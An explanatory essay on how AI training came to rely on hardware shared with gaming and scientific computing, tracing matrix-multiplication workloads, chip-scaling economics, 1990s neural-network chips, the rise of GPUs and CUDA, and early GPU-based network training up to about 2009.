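# Shared hardware behind AI, gaming, cryptocurrency and scientific computing

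## What AI training needs from hardware

Artificial intelligence (AI) shares much of its hardware with other kinds of computing. Many of the chips that train AI models were developed from graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first built to draw images in video games. People have used GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and run scientific simulations, and the factories that make GPUs also make processors for phones and laptops. A shared prerequisite is a technology that AI needs and that other uses of computing also need or have paid for.

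Training is the stage at which a model learns from data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most compute-intensive part of AI development.

### Training as arithmetic

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training finds good values for them. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account. The designers choose a loss function, a formula whose value is higher the further the model's outputs are from the right answers. For each parameter, the training program works out how a slight change would affect the loss, then shifts the parameter in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this process, called gradient descent, on successive batches of examples.

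Most of the computation in each training step is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. A network consists of layers, and in a typical layer each output is a weighted sum, found by multiplying every input by a parameter and adding the results. Multiplying a matrix of the layer's parameters by a matrix of inputs for a whole batch of examples produces all the weighted sums together. The program then works backwards through the network to find how the loss depends on each layer's inputs and on its parameters. Both calculations are also matrix multiplications, so a layer needs about three per step.

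In three published sources, matrix multiplication takes up most of the running time, but its share evidently varies with the model, the software and the chip. Warden (2015), in *Why GEMM is at the heart of deep learning*, reproduced a timing breakdown for a network of the same design as AlexNet, the image-recognition system whose 2012 success drew attention to deep learning. Layers that run as matrix multiplications took 95% of the time on a GPU and 89% on an ordinary processor. The share is smaller in language models, which use a later design, the transformer. Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020), in *Data Movement Is All You Need*, timed one layer of BERT, an early transformer, and found that matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the arithmetic but only 61% of the running time. The other steps, such as rescaling the numbers between layers, involve very little arithmetic but read and write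 a great deal of data. *Empowering Vector Architectures for ML* (2025) cites a share above 80% of running time for large language models. Engineers still measure the work by its matrix multiplications. For example, *RPEG* (2026), which models the cost of training reasoning models, counts the operations in matrix multiplications and treats most of the rest as a correction for memory speed.

Training computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each an addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run it knew of as of July 2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. *All About Rooflines*, part of the guide *How To Scale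 Your Model* by engineers at Google DeepMind, gives a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers for the H100, a data-center GPU that NVIDIA released in 2022. At that speed, one H100 would need about 16,000 years for the Grok 4 run, and 100,000 of them would need about two months if they lost no time to coordination.

### Multiplying two matrices

Multiplying two matrices, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, takes about 2n³ operations. Each entry of the product comes from multiplying the numbers in one row of A by the corresponding numbers in one column of B, then adding the n results. This takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, or about 2n operations, and the product has n² entries.

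The amount of data grows more slowly than the number of operations, 2n³. A, B and their product each hold n² numbers, or 3n² in all, so the chip performs 2n/3 operations per number, a ratio that rises with n. When n is 10, it performs about 2,000 operations on 300 numbers, or 7 per number. When n is 8,192, it performs 1.1 trillion operations on 201 million numbers, or about 5,500 per number. Adding two matrices takes only one operation for every three numbers moved, however large the matrices are.

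Large matrix multiplications run faster on chips with many arithmetic units working in parallel. No entry of the product depends on any other, so thousands of units can compute different entries at the same time. Each input number is also used in thousands of operations, so a chip that stores it near the arithmetic units after fetching it can supply them all without constantly reading from memory.

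Whether arithmetic or memory limits a computation depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte of data moved. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, the matrix multiplication with n = 8,192 has an intensity of 2,730. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* compares this with the V100, an older data-center GPU that can perform about 139 operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its memory, so arithmetic limits the speed. If one of the three dimensions shrinks from 8,192 to 128, the intensity drops to 124 and memory becomes the limit. Multiplying a matrix by a single column of numbers has an intensity below 1, so extra arithmetic units would not speed it up. The guide describes these comparisons as rules of thumb that leave out details such as the small, fast memories on the chip. At the speeds *How To Scale Your Model* lists for the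 H100, the n = 8,192 multiplication needs at least 1.1 milliseconds of arithmetic and only 0.12 milliseconds of memory traffic.

Real layers are rarely square, and the batch size usually determines whether arithmetic or memory is the limit. Passing a batch of B tokens (words or pieces of words) through a layer with D inputs and F outputs takes 2BDF operations and moves 2(BD + DF + BF) bytes at 16 bits per number. When B is much smaller than D and F, the DF term dominates the bytes and the intensity is roughly B. An H100 breaks even at an intensity of about 300, so it needs a batch of about 300 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit. Training easily exceeds this. In one example from the guide, 128 GPUs share a batch of two million tokens, or about 16,000 each. A finished model, however, generates text one token at a time, which makes the matrices long and thin, and *Performance Modeling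 and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) classes most of that work as limited by memory.

### Arithmetic, memory, links and transistors

Training AI at scale requires parallel arithmetic, fast memory, fast links between chips, and cheap transistors, all of which buyers outside AI also wanted.

Video games created the demand for parallel arithmetic. Drawing a scene means repeatedly multiplying four-by-four matrices by vectors, which Dive into Deep Learning's *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks (AlexNet)* describes as strikingly similar to the arithmetic of an image-recognition network. The chapter also explains that many slow cores outperform a few fast ones because power consumption rises roughly with the square of clock speed. The power that runs one fast core can run sixteen cores at a quarter of the speed, which together do four times the work. An ordinary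 processor can use this approach only to a limited extent, because each of its cores has bulky circuitry for running any kind of program quickly.

How fast a chip does arithmetic also depends on numeric precision, the number of bits it uses to store a number. Scientific simulation commonly uses 64 bits (FP64). AI training works well with 16, and some AI calculations use as few as 4 (FP4). Lower precision means fewer bytes to move and usually faster arithmetic, so a speed in FLOP/s means little unless the precision is also given. How To Scale Your Model, for example, lists one Google chip as doing about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

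Fast memory also helped game graphics, and GPUs had memory connections at least ten times as wide as those of many ordinary processors. The Stanford course CS149 (2025) compares a 64-bit connection on an ordinary processor with a 1,024-bit connection on a GPU that uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor.

Builders of supercomputers wanted fast links because a weather or physics simulation spreads one problem over many processors. Such links, between chips or between machines, are called interconnect. They also matter when two chips share the work of multiplying matrices A and B. If each chip holds half the columns of A and the matching half of the rows of B, it can calculate only part of the sum behind every entry of the product, so the chips must exchange these partial sums and add them. With the link and chip speeds in an example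 from How To Scale Your Model, the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic when the dimension that the chips split is below about 8,755, so a faster processor would not help without a faster link.

Transistors, the switches that make up all these chips, became cheap because of the much larger market for personal computers and phones. Manufacturers improve them in generations called process nodes. A newer node fits more transistors in the same area, which leaves room for more arithmetic units and memory on the chip.

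A chip can be strong in one of these respects and weak in another, so the *Inference Performance Index*, which Epoch AI published in November 2026, compares chips for running AI models by their memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as their FLOP/s. This variation also makes it hard for governments to define an "AI chip" by a single number.

### Historical, technical and economic dependence

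One technology can depend on another without depending on a particular version of it. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of the computer, which needs switching components but can use relays, vacuum tubes or transistors. Some of the shared hardware that AI depends on is likewise easier to replace than the rest. This dependence takes three forms.

Historical dependence means that another market paid for a technology's development. GPUs are the obvious example, but software has a similar history. The matrix-multiplication routine in Warden's account belongs to BLAS, a library of linear algebra programs that dates from 1979. Warden knew matrices from 3D graphics but had never heard of BLAS until he tried to make neural networks run faster.

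Technical dependence means that the same part serves both AI and other uses. Ivanov and colleagues ran their BERT experiments on Lassen, a supercomputer with four V100 GPUs in each node. A machine like that can run physics simulations as well as train language models, so a restriction on the V100 would have affected both.

Economic dependence means that two uses compete for the same factories, even if they buy different chips. Sastry and colleagues describe the supply chain for AI chips as highly inelastic, meaning that output cannot rise quickly when demand does. A few companies dominate several of its steps, including chip design, fabrication and the lithography that prints the finest circuit patterns. When AI companies order more chips, other customers can expect to wait longer or pay more.

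A technology can lose its historical dependence on other markets, which is about who funded its development, and keep its economic dependence, which is about who is competing for production capacity now. Google designed its tensor processing unit (TPU) for neural networks, around a unit that multiplies matrices, and no game company had to pay for that. But a TPU still needs HBM and transistors from an advanced process node. Historical dependence fades as AI companies fund each new generation themselves. Economic dependence can grow over the same years, because the revenue that funds this development also pays for larger orders. The orders are already large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's computing power alone at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the AI computing power of one H100.

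### Selective slowing

AI compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, most of it in specialized data-center chips. Selective slowing means slowing the growth of AI compute while leaving other computing roughly unaffected. People ask about it because of differential technological development, which Bostrom described in *Existential Risks* (2002) as trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues add in *Differential technology development* (2022) that this approach is useful in practice only when people can anticipate a technology's effects and change its timing relative to other technologies.

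Shared hardware puts that last condition in doubt. If AI and other computing rely on the same part, limiting that part slows both. If they share only the factories, a cap on AI chips might free production capacity for phones and games, but it might also remove money that now pays for better factories. Slower progress in process nodes would affect nearly every kind of computing. Transistors are among the most general-purpose technologies, and Sandberg expects differential development to work less well for such technologies, whose effects are hard to predict and mix good with bad.

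Sastry and colleagues recommend that rules on computing power exclude non-AI computing and small-scale AI work. They use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-center chips for AI, which leaves out gaming cards and phones. The exclusion is harder to apply in practice, because a matrix multiplication looks much the same in a language model as in a simulation. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists as unsolved both how to specify which chips and clusters are suited to training and how to classify what a computer is working on. Ownership is not a clear guide to how hardware is used either. Epoch AI estimates that the parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory own about a third of the world's AI compute, and they divide it among frontier models, cloud customers and other internal uses.

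Shared hardware raises two questions. The first is how far games, phones, supercomputers and web services determined when deep learning became practical, and how much later it would have come without them. The second is whether anyone can now slow AI compute without slowing the rest of computing. Governments have tried to do this with export controls on AI chips.

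## Chip scaling and early neural-network chips, 1965 to 2000

For most of the twentieth century, AI researchers used computers that other customers had paid to improve. Those computers improved mainly because transistors shrank. As they did, factories and chip designs became more expensive, and companies could afford the newest process nodes only for products with large sales. Several companies built chips specifically for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but their market was too small for them to keep up.

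### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Under Moore's law, manufacturers fit about twice as many transistors on a chip every two years without making it larger or more expensive. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, explained the trend in 1965 in terms of cost. A chip with very few components makes poor use of its packaging, and a chip with very many is likely to contain a defect. The cost per component is lowest at some number in between, and Moore observed that this number was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the pace to every two years, which multiplies the count by about 1,000 in two decades. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes Moore's law as an observed trend driven by better manufacturing tools, not a law of physics. It also notes that for at least a decade, names such as "seven-nanometer" have identified a generation of chips rather than the size of anything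 on them.

Until the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors made them faster without increasing the power used per unit of chip area. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. Suppose a new manufacturing process reduces a transistor's dimensions and voltage to 0.7 of their old values. The transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit on the chip, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power consumption is proportional to its capacitance (now 0.7 of the old value), the square of its voltage (0.49) and its switching rate (1.4), which multiply to about half. A chip of the same size therefore uses about the same power and runs no hotter, although it can do almost three times as much work.

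Dennard scaling ended around 2005 because transistors run at still lower voltages leak too much current when switched off. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, cite a standard benchmark on which general-purpose processors improved by 52% a year from 1985 to 2005, or tenfold every five to six years. The rate then fell to 22% a year. Before the slowdown, programmers could simply wait for the next processor to run the same program faster.

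Neural-network research depended on this progress. In *Deep Learning Hardware*, LeCun (2019) recalls that models from the 1950s to the 1980s mostly used neurons with only two possible values, because multiplication took too much computing power. Backpropagation, the backward calculation in each training step, needs neurons whose output varies smoothly. LeCun gives this as one reason the method did not catch on until the late 1980s, when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add operations per second.

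### Who paid for smaller transistors

The first customers for electronic computers were governments, especially their armed forces. ENIAC, completed in 1946, mainly calculated artillery tables. Military and space programs could justify very expensive machines, and the US government kept subsidizing semiconductor research during the Cold War because it saw computing as an advantage over the Soviet Union, according to *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay by Gwern about regulating chip factories.

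Consumer products then provided a much larger market. In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel for a chip for a desktop calculator. Intel made a small general-purpose processor and programmed it to work as a calculator, rather than designing a circuit that could do nothing else. The Intel 4004, released in 1971, was the first commercial microprocessor, and other customers could use it by changing the software.

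Thompson and Spanuth describe what followed as the cycle of a general-purpose technology. Sales paid for better processors, which attracted new kinds of users, whose purchases paid for further improvements. Personal computers kept the cycle going for decades. By 2018 more than two billion were in use, and Intel alone had spent $183 billion on research and new factories in ten years. Researchers training neural networks on workstations in 1990 benefited from the early part of this spending, though they had contributed almost nothing to it.

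### Factories, designs and fixed costs

A chip maker has to pay for the factory and the design before it sells anything. *Slowing Moore's Law* puts the price of a factory at about $1.5 billion in 1998, $2 billion in 2004, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010, and projects more than $32 billion for 2028. On these figures, the price would rise by an average of about 11% a year from 1998 to 2028, the same rate Thompson and Spanuth report for leading factories over 25 years. It rose by about 5% a year from 1998 to 2004 and by more than 16% a year from 2004 to 2010.

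Rock's law, an industry rule of thumb that the cost of chip-making equipment doubles every four years, has not held up well. The essay quotes a 2003 article in which Ross pointed out that a factory should already have cost $10 billion under this rule, but the actual price was about $2 billion and had hardly changed since the late 1990s. Factories had also become more productive, processing 40 to 50 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) an hour, up from 20 in the early 1990s. A more expensive factory can therefore still make cheaper transistors if it has enough orders to stay busy.

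Chip design has the same economics on a smaller scale. If a design costs $50 million, it adds $5,000 to the cost of each chip when the company sells 10,000 chips, and $5 when it sells 10 million. If manufacturing adds $50 per chip in both cases, the first chip costs $5,050 and the second $55, even if the two chips are equally complicated. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that in 2018 a specialized processor cost about $80 million to develop on the newest technology and about $30 million on an older one.

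Therefore, only large markets could support products at the newest nodes, and fewer manufacturers could afford to make them. Thompson and Spanuth count 25 companies with a leading-edge factory in 2002–2003 and four by 2014–2016. Over a similar period, the cost of building factories and developing processes rose about 13% a year, while the overall chip market grew about 5%.

In the late 1980s, it became practical for small companies to order chips from someone else's factory, as design software improved and the first "fabless" companies, which design chips but do not manufacture them, appeared. Rückert and Merényi (2012), in *Parallel Neural Hardware*, credit this change with making neural-network chips affordable for small teams in industry and universities. But these teams could use only processes one or two generations behind those of the big semiconductor companies, and they did not get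 mass-production prices. Under ideal Dennard scaling, each generation improves performance by a factor of almost three, so a design two generations behind started with about an eighth of the performance.

### The neural-network chips

These chips were early AI accelerators, meaning chips designed mainly for neural-network calculations. Some were digital, and others were analog, using physical quantities such as current to represent numbers.

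Intel announced the best-known analog chip, the 80170 or ETANN (Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network), in 1989. It had 64 neurons and 10,240 connections, and it stored the strength of each connection as electrical charge. In such analog designs, each input is multiplied by a connection strength to produce a current, and the currents add up on a shared wire, so the chip needs no separate adding circuit. *Artificial neural networks in hardware* (Misra and Saha, 2010) reports that ETANN could process two billion connections per second, each a multiplication and an addition, but with an accuracy of only 4 bits. The chip could not learn by itself, so an attached computer had to calculate the connection strengths and load them. According to WikiChip, Intel's own board held up to eight of the chips, which gives about 82,000 connections in all.

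Engineers used ETANN chips in an audio synthesizer and an image-processing machine. The Computer History Museum also mentions an attempt to base a missile seeker on the chip. It quotes the computer columnist John C. Dvorak, "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing," and describes neural networks at the time as close to a dead end for applications.

Adaptive Solutions took a digital approach with CNAPS. Its N64000 chip had 64 small processors that carried out the same instruction at the same time on different data. Each processor had a multiplier for 9-bit and 16-bit whole numbers and 4 kilobytes of memory for connection strengths, for a total of 256 kilobytes across the chip. CNAPS was programmable, so it could run different kinds of neural network. Physicists used CNAPS boards to filter data from electron–proton collisions, a task that requires almost immediate decisions.

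Siemens built its SYNAPSE-1 computer from several copies of a chip called the MA-16, which multiplied four-by-four matrices of 16-bit numbers. The MA-16 was a systolic array, a grid of arithmetic units in which each unit performs one step and passes its result to the next. Google used the same arrangement in its TPU in 2015. SYNAPSE-1 stored the network's connection strengths in separate memory chips, so the size of the MA-16 did not limit the size of the network, but each connection strength had to travel further to reach the arithmetic units.

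Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, had its own series of chips. LeCun, who joined the group in 1988, reports that its ANNA chip ran a character-recognition network with 130,000 connections in about a millisecond, roughly 500 times faster than the best workstations and with similar accuracy. Another chip, Net32k, had 256 neurons with 128 connections each, and LeCun gives its speed as 320 billion operations per second. *Analog CMOS Neural Network with 32k Connections and a Programmable Architecture* (1990) describes a chip of the same dimensions, and Bell Labs' summary of the paper gives a speed of over 100 billion operations per second at less than one watt. Each of these operations did much less than a multiplication on a workstation, because the connections could take only two or three values.

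### Why none of them lasted

Peak speed was a poor guide to how useful these machines were. Misra and Saha report a test in which Ienne and colleagues trained a small network on two commercial neural computers. Most training runs were either slower than on an ordinary workstation or only moderately faster. The test was unfavorable to parallel machines because a small network gives them little work to divide among their processors, but many networks of the time were small.

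Hammerstrom, in *A Survey Of Bio-Inspired And Other Alternative Architectures*, describes a more general problem known as Amdahl's law, which is that the part of a task a chip does not speed up limits the gain on the whole task. If neural-network arithmetic takes 90% of the running time and a special chip does it 100 times faster, the whole task runs only about nine times faster. Reading a bank check, for instance, also involves scanning it, finding the handwriting and separating the digits. Hammerstrom calls off-the-shelf chips "the winning strategy", although he had designed the competing CNAPS. He also attributes their success to manufacturing volume, existing software and a wider range of uses.

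ANNA's history illustrates these advantages. A general-purpose processor improving by 52% a year would have needed almost 15 years to close a 500-fold gap in speed. But LeCun writes that field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure, ran the same kind of network as fast as ANNA two years later. FPGAs had many other buyers, and engineers gave them some of the benefit of a special design by using an unconventional number format that required less hardware. Bell Labs came close to using ANNA and Net32k to read envelopes and checks, but chose software on digital signal processors, another off-the-shelf product. By the late 1990s, the group's neural networks were reading between 10% and 20% of all checks in the United States.

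The application therefore succeeded commercially, but the special chips for it did not. Researchers could have used more speed. LeCun recalls that training a simple character-recognition network on a workstation could take weeks. But there were too few researchers to pay for a new chip every two years, and from the mid-1990s most machine-learning researchers lost interest in neural networks. LeCun blames this decline on scarce data and inadequate software as well as slow computers, so better neural chips alone might not have prevented it. He also thinks many of the chips were too inflexible or served types of network that never proved useful.

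### When a specialized chip pays

If a specialized chip is 10 times faster than a general-purpose processor, the processor's speed must double log₂(10), or about 3.3, times to catch up. At one doubling every 18 months, this takes 5 years, and the designers may spend much of that time getting the chip to market. Catching up takes more than 16 years if speed doubles only every 5 years.

Thompson and Spanuth add cost to this comparison. In their model, a buyer can spend the same money on one specialized chip or on a series of general-purpose processors, each used for four years and then replaced by a better one. The specialized chip's speed never changes. It is the better purchase if

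P<sub>s</sub> / P<sub>u</sub> ≥ (e<sup>rT</sup> − 1) / (rT), with r = ln(1 + λ).

P<sub>s</sub> is the speed of the specialized chip, P<sub>u</sub> is the speed of the first general-purpose processor, and λ is the yearly rate at which such processors improve. T is how many years the series lasts for the price of one specialized chip. The right-hand side is the average speed of the series over that time, relative to its starting speed.

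Sales affect the model through T. Each kind of chip costs $50 to manufacture. Fixed costs add another $50 to each general-purpose processor, while the specialized chip has $30 million of fixed costs, divided among all the chips sold. If a company sells 167,000 specialized chips, fixed costs add $180 to each, for a total of $230. The same money would buy 2.3 general-purpose processors, which would last about nine years. When processors improve by 48% a year, their average speed over nine years is about 10 times their starting speed. A specialized chip that is 10 times faster therefore just breaks even at 167,000 sales.

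Thompson and Spanuth take 48% from US government figures for price-performance, or computing power per dollar, in 2000–2004. By 2008–2013 the rate was 8%, and the number of chips needed to break even was much lower:

| Speed advantage of the specialized chip | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 |

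The right-hand column is less realistic than the left. At 27,000 sales, the specialized chip costs as much as 11.6 general-purpose processors, which would last 46 years if used one after another for four years each, longer than anyone keeps a chip. A buyer whose work divides easily, as neural-network training often does, could instead buy 12 general-purpose processors at once and get more speed for about the same money, not counting the extra electricity. The model also leaves out the cost of rewriting software, which Thompson and Spanuth consider separately. At their estimate of $11 a line, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines would add about $1 million.

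The left-hand column fits the experience of the 1990s better, although it uses 2018 costs and a chip was probably cheaper to design in 1990. General-purpose processors were improving by around 50% a year, and a neural-network chip would have needed far more sales than a few laboratories and check-reading systems could provide. GPUs were the main specialized processors to spread widely in this period, because gamers bought millions of them.

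## From game graphics to AlexNet, 1999 to 2012

Games gave GPUs the mass market that the neural-network chips of the 1990s had lacked. Between 1999 and 2012, graphics cards developed from fixed circuits for drawing triangles into processors that could run many kinds of parallel program. Game developers wanted most of the changes, and scientists wanted some of the later ones. A few neural-network researchers used these cards, at first by expressing their calculations as graphics operations and later by programming the cards directly. In 2012 a team won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a network trained on two gaming cards.

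### How a graphics card draws a scene

A game represents each object as a mesh of triangles. The graphics card has to turn these triangles into colored pixels, usually dozens of times a second. It works in stages, and engineers call the sequence the graphics pipeline:

1. The card finds where each corner, or vertex, of a triangle appears on the screen. It multiplies the vertex's position by a four-by-four matrix, which takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions, and then divides by a number that grows with distance, so that faraway objects look smaller.
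2. It works out which pixels each triangle covers.
3. It calculates a color for each of those pixels from the lighting and from a texture, an image such as brick or skin that covers the object's surface.
4. It compares the pixel's distance from the viewer with that of anything already in the same place, and keeps the nearer one.

A graphics card can calculate each vertex's position and each pixel's color independently of the others, so it can do thousands of these calculations at once and in any order. Ian Buck, who later helped create NVIDIA's CUDA software, told The Next Platform that early programs for coloring pixels had only four to eight instructions but ran on a million pixels sixty times a second. That is 240 to 480 million instructions a second for one stage of a simple game.

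Drawing also moves a lot of data, because the card reads textures and distances and writes colors for every pixel. Lindholm, Nickolls and colleagues (2008), in *NVIDIA Tesla*, calculate that one image of 1,600 by 1,200 pixels takes up 368 megabytes if the card stores 16 samples per pixel to smooth jagged edges. Writing such an image 60 times a second would take 22 gigabytes per second, not counting texture reads. Compression and other shortcuts avoid much of this traffic, but the gaming card the paper describes, NVIDIA's GeForce 8800 of 2006, still had a 384-bit connection to its memory, six times as wide as that of many ordinary processors.

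A game needs the whole image on time, but it doesn't matter exactly when each pixel is ready. GPU designers could therefore leave out much of the circuitry that makes an ordinary processor's cores fast and use the space for arithmetic units. When one group of pixels has to wait for memory, the GPU works on another group. The GeForce 8800 had 128 small cores and could keep more than 12,000 threads, or separate runs of a program, in progress at once.

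### From fixed functions to shaders

The first 3D cards for personal computers handled only pixels and left the vertices to the computer's main processor. More than 60 companies started up to serve this market, according to *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)* (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, 2021), a history by two NVIDIA researchers and the company's former chief scientist. In 1999 NVIDIA's GeForce 256 combined both kinds of work on one chip, which the company named a GPU. Game developers could adjust its settings, but its formulas for lighting and color were fixed in the circuitry.

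Developers wanted effects that those formulas could not produce, so manufacturers let them write their own short programs, called shaders. NVIDIA's GeForce 3 accepted shaders for vertices in 2001. The Radeon 9700, from NVIDIA's competitor ATI, accepted them for pixels in 2002 and calculated with 24-bit floating-point numbers. NVIDIA's GeForce FX then raised the precision to 32 bits.

These cards had separate processors for vertices and pixels, typically about one vertex processor for every three pixel processors. A scene with large triangles kept the pixel processors busy but left the vertex processors idle, and a scene with small triangles did the opposite. Engineers solved this by building a single type of processor that could do either job. Microsoft's Xbox 360 console had an early version in 2005, and the GeForce 8800 followed a year later. Lindholm and colleagues explain that a processor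 flexible enough for both jobs could also run programs unrelated to graphics.

### Neural networks disguised as graphics

Scientists had noticed how fast these cards were before the single-processor design arrived. Dally and colleagues report a peak of 108 billion FLOP/s for the GeForce 6 series, compared with 8 billion for an ordinary processor of the time. But programmers could use that speed only through graphics commands, so they had to express every calculation as drawing a picture.

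Oh and Jung (2004), in *GPU implementation of neural networks*, used a graphics card to run a network that detected text in images. The network classified each pixel as part of a letter or not, based on the surrounding 11-by-11 square. Oh and Jung stored the network's parameters as one texture and a large batch of inputs as another, then had the card draw a rectangle covering the whole screen. For the pixel in row i and column j, a shader multiplied the entries in row i of the first texture by those in column j of the second and added up the results, so the pixel's "color" was one entry of the matrix product. A second drawing pass applied the formula that turns each sum into a neuron's output.

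On a Radeon 9700 Pro, the network ran about 20 times as fast as on an ordinary processor. Creating the textures took 88% of the card's time and the arithmetic 12%. Oh and Jung did not train the network on the card. They noted that no graphics hardware was dedicated to neural networks, but that ordinary cards were a cheap alternative to specially designed chips.

Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005), in *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, also wanted to avoid special-purpose chips. One of them had observed or worked on several projects to build machine-learning hardware, and the machines were typically expensive, poorly documented and obsolete within a few years. A high-end graphics card cost $200 to $500, and each new generation ran existing code faster.

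Researchers trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using about twenty shaders. A shader could not pass a number to the shader for the next pixel, so adding up a list took a series of drawing passes. With 1,000 neurons in its middle layer, the network trained 3.3 times as fast on NVIDIA's GeForce 6800 Ultra as it did with a basic program on a Pentium 4. Intel's math library made the Pentium 2.2 times as fast, which left the card only about 1.5 times as fast as the Pentium. With 200 neurons in that layer, the Pentium was faster.

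An ATI card was up to seven times as fast as the basic program, but the network it trained made about twice as many errors. Training makes many tiny changes to each parameter, and ATI's 24-bit numbers were too coarse to record them. Near 1, these numbers are about 0.000015 apart, so adding 0.000001 to 1 leaves it unchanged. The gaps between 32-bit numbers are about 128 times smaller. The 24-bit numbers were precise enough for coloring pixels and for running a network that had already been trained.

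In *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing*, Chellapilla, Puri and Simard (2006) turned to convolutional networks, which slide small grids of parameters, called filters, across an image and calculate a weighted sum at each position. They copied the pixels under each position into a large matrix, so that a single matrix multiplication could apply every filter at every position. On an ordinary processor with a BLAS library, this method made the network 2.4 to 3.0 times as fast as the original program. A GPU version that used pixel shaders was 3.1 to 4.1 times as fast as the original. The GPU was less than twice as fast as well-written code for the processor, and much harder to program.

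### CUDA

At Stanford, Buck was the main developer of Brook, a programming language that later let scientists use GPUs without writing graphics commands. He joined NVIDIA in 2004 and worked with many others on CUDA, a software platform for general calculations on GPUs. William Dally, who led Stanford's research on a related type of processor, had been advising NVIDIA on the design of the GeForce 8 series since 2003. In *The Origins of GPU Computing*, Dally and Hanrahan trace GPU computing directly to government-funded academic research, so gamers did not pay for all of its development.

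NVIDIA introduced CUDA in 2006, together with the GeForce 8800, and released it to programmers in 2007. It let them write a function in the C language that describes the work of one thread, without having to express the calculation in terms of triangles, textures or colors. To add two lists of a million numbers, an ordinary program repeats the same step a million times, while a CUDA program starts a million threads that each add one pair.

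CUDA also removed two restrictions that had slowed neural networks. A shader could write only to its own pixel, but a CUDA thread could write anywhere in the card's main memory. Threads in the same group could share 16 kilobytes of fast memory on the chip and wait for one another, so they could add up a long sum without a new drawing pass for each step. In a matrix multiplication, they could load a block of numbers once and use each number many times.

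NVIDIA aimed CUDA largely at scientists and engineers. An article in ACM Queue lists chemistry, physics, equation solving, sorting and searching among its early uses, and Microprocessor Report wrote in 2008 that CUDA was steadily winning customers in science and engineering. NVIDIA (2011) promoted Tesla, its brand for scientific computing, for climate modeling, space exploration, medical imaging and biology. Tianhe-1A, a Chinese machine that was then the world's fastest supercomputer, used more than 7,000 Tesla GPUs.

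The company also paid for university centers that taught CUDA, and it changed its chips at scientists' request. The first CUDA chip had no hardware for 64-bit arithmetic. The Fermi generation of 2010 could perform 750 billion 64-bit operations per second. It also had memory that detects and corrects errors, which are a serious risk in simulations that run for weeks.

AMD, which made competing GPUs, could also have done this. It adopted Brook for its own chips. A column from the IEEE Computer Society calls NVIDIA's decision to invest in CUDA in 2005 a "big bet" and says other demands distracted AMD.

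### How gaming paid for it

NVIDIA told its shareholders in 2010 that a leading GPU took hundreds of engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Sales to gamers spread this fixed cost over far more cards than laboratories would have bought. NVIDIA could offer scientists an affordable product because it based its gaming, workstation and scientific cards on the same designs. From the GeForce 8 series onward, gaming cards therefore supported CUDA whether or not their buyers used it, and a student with a gaming computer could write CUDA programs.

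NVIDIA's accounts show how it ranked these markets, but not exactly how much money moved between them. In 2009, its *Segment Information* described a GPU segment that consisted mainly of GeForce products for personal computers. NVIDIA counted Tesla in its professional segment, alongside Quadro cards for designers' workstations, so that segment's revenue figure combines the two. The lack of a separate Tesla segment suggests that scientific computing was still a small business. By comparison, NVIDIA's 2012 letter to shareholders reported $360 million in revenue from mobile processors alone.

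NVIDIA kept investing in CUDA through two years of losses. NVIDIA (2010) reported a loss of $30.0 million for the fiscal year that ended in January 2009 and $68.0 million for the next. It was profitable in both years by its own measure, which excludes certain costs. NVIDIA's *Fiscal Year 2012 Form 10-K* (2012) still described the company as the maker of chips that "bring games and home movies to life."

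### Training with CUDA, 2008 to 2011

Neural-network researchers adopted CUDA quickly. Jung, who had represented a network as textures in 2004, co-wrote *Neural Network Implementation Using CUDA and OpenMP* (Jang, Park and Jung, 2008). The first experiments with very large networks followed in 2009.

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabeled data one layer at a time. They compared a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 cores, with a dual-core processor running a highly optimized BLAS library. The times are for one million training examples:

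| Parameters in the layer | Dual-core processor | GTX 280 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 million | 8 minutes | 39 seconds | 12.9 times |
| 4.2 million | 50 minutes | 3 minutes | 16.2 times |
| 37 million | 26 hours | 23 minutes | 68.0 times |
| 45 million | 35 hours | 29 minutes | 72.6 times |

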